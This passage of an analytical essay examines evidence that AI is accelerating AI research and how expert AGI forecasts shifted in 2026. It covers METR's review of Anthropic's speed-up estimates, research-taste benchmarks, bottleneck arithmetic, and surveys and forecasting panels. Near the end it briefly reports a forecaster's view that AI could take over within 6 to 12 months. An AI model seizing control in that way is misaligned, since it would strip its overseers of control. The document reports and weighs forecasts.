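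METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the main estimate, which is 1.9 times the old pace, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

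Outsiders can't check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Its reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

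METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Its judgment deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, but much less than data that other people could reanalyse.

The most important finding for premise 5 may be METR's report that AI working on its own does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came from people working with AI.

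### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

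In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under 2x and a statement that exceeding 2x seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the doubling threshold.

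On November 10 Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic says it doesn't think this model meets the threshold but isn't certain. The two statements are compatible because the report is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company thinks its research is going.

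The filing is therefore largely a forecast. Anthropic has better data for this forecast than anyone else, but it was about to sell shares to investors who hope the forecast is right. METR's estimate is stronger evidence for premise 5 because it describes progress that has already happened.

### Running experiments and choosing them

AI systems are already very good at experiments with a fixed goal. As a test, Anthropic asks each new model to take the same program, which trains a small AI model, and make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains real models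 52 times as fast.

A more open-ended experiment asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its score was the share of a gap that the researchers closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents designed all its own experiments and recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

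Models do much worse when they have to judge whether a project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. They kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher than the other. Claude Fable 5 chose the higher-scoring proposal 60% of the time, while *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would do so 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

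Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but in only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such same-question pairs give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question as asked, whereas a researcher might prefer the proposal that changes the question to make it more useful.

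Being good at agent work doesn't seem to help models much on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests.

People don't judge proposals very reliably either. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the researchers felt confident and gave the two proposals very different scores. The test's correct answers are also the experts' opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which worked. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right, but a score near 50% is no evidence of that.

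Anthropic also studied its researchers' real sessions with Claude. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a model can often improve on a bad decision, but a researcher who always took its advice would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

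### What stays slow

The main objection to premise 5 is that speeding up most of a job can leave the whole nearly as slow as the rest of it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s*, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days become 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

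Some of those 20 days might be spent waiting for experiments. An agent can propose ten times as many experiments in an afternoon, but the company still has the same number of chips to run them on, and experiments already take up much of its R&D compute. Methods that work in small models also often fail in large ones, so the final tests have to use a lot of compute. Other days might be spent checking the work. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Someone has to choose among those ideas, and models do this badly on TASTE.

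Cotra estimates that these limits already mean researchers' labor has to speed up about 10 times to double the pace of AI progress, with a lot of uncertainty. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributes half and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't change, labor has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

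On these assumptions, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the rate of progress. Cotra draws an alarming conclusion from this, because it would mean that AI has already made researchers far more productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The same arithmetic can also support scepticism, because researchers would need ever larger gains from AI just to keep progress at the new rate.

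The usual reply to the argument from Amdahl's law is that the 20 days of slow work can shrink too, because AI could take over some of that work or reduce the need for it.

| What changes in the 100-day project | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes 80 days of work ten times faster | 8 + 20 = 28 | 3.6 times |
| It also takes over half of the other 20 days | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5.3 times |
| It takes over three quarters of them | 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 | 6.9 times |
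| All 20 days are experiments, and better choices make them twice as efficient | 8 + 10 = 18 | 5.6 times |

All these figures are invented, but the last row shows why the choice of experiments matters. A model that chooses experiments well needs less compute, which can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed code change before an engineer merges it. In a test on past code, this review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's chat service, so people still need to check the code.

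Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be a strong answer to the objection if outsiders could see the reasoning, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year. Todd's projection extends a trend in how much work Claude leads, but the last few percent of a job may well be much harder than the first 26 percent.

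### Faster progress and missing ideas

Doubling the pace of progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily help researchers find a missing idea sooner. A company's models could improve twice as fast at the tasks they already do, and the company could still have no model that learns on the job for months.

Anthropic argues that this worry overstates the importance of flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Models are now good at that kind of work. Raffel's retests partly support this argument, since most of the proposed improvements to the transformer gave no benefit, and a field with many candidate ideas and few good ones gains a lot from being able to test them easily.

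The reply is more convincing for continual learning than for understanding the physical world. Continual learning is already a clear problem, and researchers can measure how much a model forgets, so teams of agents could try thousands of remedies, much as they did with weak supervisors. They would still need large and expensive runs to test whether remedies that work in small models also work in leading ones. Understanding the physical world is a vaguer goal. If Mitchell is right that nobody knows what a world model must contain, people or models first have to decide what to test, and TASTE gives little reason to trust models with that decision.

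Anthropic concedes that more compute and data may be unable to give LLMs the judgment of a great researcher. LLMs would then lack one of the abilities needed to work out what else they are missing. People have that judgment and could continue the research, but it could go no faster than they can choose good problems and recognise good answers.

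## What AI researchers believe about the path

The most quoted survey on whether today's research leads to AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which published the results in its March 2025 report, *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the survey's best-known result, that 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

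The quoted wording concerns only scaling and doesn't mention language models. It therefore bears on the claim that scaling alone is enough to reach AGI, but hardly at all on the claims that LLMs will reach it with additions or that LLM research will find whatever else is needed. News reports blurred this distinction. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the subject to language models. Fortune (2025) was closer to the wording when it wrote that most academics seemed to agree with Yann LeCun, who had also been talking about scaling alone.

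Researchers who answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question can still disagree about whether AGI will be based on an LLM. Suppose one researcher gives scaling alone a 15% chance of producing AGI by 2045, because she doubts that a larger model will ever remember last week's work. She gives another 50% to an LLM with a lasting memory and some new kind of training. She would answer "unlikely", even though she puts the chance of AGI based on an LLM at 65%. A colleague who expects the field to abandon LLMs altogether would give the same answer.

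Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, may be closer to the first researcher than the second. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she calls for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger", and an LLM could be one part of such a system.

It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. TechSpot reported it as a share of all 475 respondents, but they could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If only 31% had answered the question about AGI, the 76% would be about 112 people.

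AAAI also had respondents choose between two priorities, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. This gives some support to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want the field to drop AGI as its main goal, but it doesn't show that the majority opposes AGI. Most respondents did not want to halt the pursuit, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. People could also choose the first priority either because they think AGI is near and dangerous or because they think it is a fantasy.

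All these answers date from early 2025 or earlier. The respondents had not seen the coding agents of that winter or the mathematical proofs of 2026, and some would surely answer differently now.

### Surveys of dates and a standing panel

Other surveys have asked whether or when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews two large surveys of AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which roughly means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, the median researcher gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys probably explains much of the shift.

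O'Donovan and colleagues ran a separate survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and 25% did neither. This is compatible with the AAAI result, because a person can think both that AGI is inevitable and that it needs ideas nobody has had yet.

The best source on how opinion has changed is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. The panel began in 2025 with 339 experts from companies, universities and policy organisations. It also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events in general.

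The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did.

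The median expert gave an 80% chance, with 2050 as the median year. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the median answers to two separate questions may not match any one panelist's views.

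The panel's estimates of AI's likely importance in 2040 rose slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Panelists used a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

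Some of the panel's short-term forecasts already look too conservative. In the same spring survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the report came out. One event can't show that 60% was wrong, but it is stronger evidence against the forecasts of the quarter of experts who gave 30% or less than against those of the quarter who gave 81% or more. A panelist could still reasonably reply that mathematics turned out to be easier for AI than office work,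 and that AGI depends more on office work.

### Why the figures are so far apart

A separate open survey collected volunteers' forecasts about AI in 2025. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 20 years before the LEAP experts' date, although the definition is at least as demanding. The most likely explanation is that people who expect rapid progress are more willing to volunteer forecasts.

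Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted the year's results slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results don't show which group to believe. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

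Refusals can also bias a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed that AI threatens human existence. He later served on the panel behind AAAI's report. If other researchers also avoid surveys whose framing they dislike, two surveys of the same profession can have quite different respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues, whose response rate was 7.6%, expect some self-selection in their own results.

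Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of fully automating every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to defend. O'Donovan and colleagues left AGI undefined, so the 51% who agreed may have had different definitions in mind. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up gives two versions of its definition. The main text refers to the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote refers to "top human performance".

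The format of survey answers can also mislead. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that one LEAP question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute had presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a probability. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected the wording. The same critic objected that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious, leaving people who expected less progress without a suitable choice.

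### Universities, companies and their interests

In March 2025, Fortune contrasted the AAAI result with predictions from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. It described the dispute as one between sceptical academics and optimistic companies, as people often do. But it compared ordinary researchers with chief executives, and the two groups differ in more than where they work.

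The AAAI percentages don't show what company researchers think. Assuming everyone answered the question, the share of other respondents who called scaling unlikely to work was 94% if no company researchers did, and about 70% if all of them did. Most of the other respondents were therefore sceptical in either case, but the share of company researchers who were sceptical could be anything from none to all.

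O'Donovan and colleagues compare sectors, but not on the question about AGI. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% to 4%). That difference is small, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if working for a company simply made people believe its publicity.

Fortune (2026) reported that leading AI figures at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January clearly disagreed over how close current models are to human intelligence. Financial interests can also favor skepticism about LLMs. LeCun's new company depends on investors who believe that LLMs are not enough, so his forecast warrants about as much caution as Amodei's.

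Researchers with no financial stake in AI may still favour their own methods. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning needs at least 50% symbolic techniques. But 79% of the same group said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so the result partly reflects how important specialists think their own field is. Only 37.4% thought a process needed guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning. The chapter's chairs, who have long worked on formal methods, suggested that the field should communicate the success of those methods better. They may be right, but they could also have considered whether their colleagues understood the methods and still disagreed. Researchers who have spent ten years scaling neural networks presumably favour their own methods too.

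### Changes of mind in 2026

Individual forecasters can explain why they changed their estimates, information that a survey median doesn't include. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland lead forecasting at the AI Futures Project. In their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI progresses from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They revised their estimates several times in 2026, moving them both earlier and later.

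*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay them further. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

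In April they moved the other way when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's newer data had led him to shorten his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The second reason rests much more on impression than the first. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change.

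The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This means a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

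Their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong, and several simpler extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Several of these extrapolations rely on figures from Anthropic, so together they provide less independent support than their number suggests. If the pace were 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times rather than 1.7, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it acknowledges possible errors. It also wants companies to pause or slow down, and early dates support its argument for doing so.

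*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other reactions to the same report, including new predictions by Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on learning from human feedback. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and he thinks many of them are making changes they should have made months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying. He also notes that many sceptics remain.

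Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and founding member of OpenAI, changed his mind about coding agents in late 2025. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that in October he called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He did not give a new date for AGI.

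Wiblin was finishing a video on why experts' estimates of the time to AGI had grown longer during 2025 when opinion shifted back toward shorter estimates. One reason the estimates had grown longer was that large advances had failed to appear. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

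As far as Wiblin could tell in July 2026, the agents that changed so many minds had involved no progress on continual learning or world models. Developers had used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step of a long task. This was good reason for people who had thought agents would stay unreliable without a new idea to change their minds, but those who think AGI requires lasting learning on the job had much less reason to do so, at least until models began to improve with practice later in the year.
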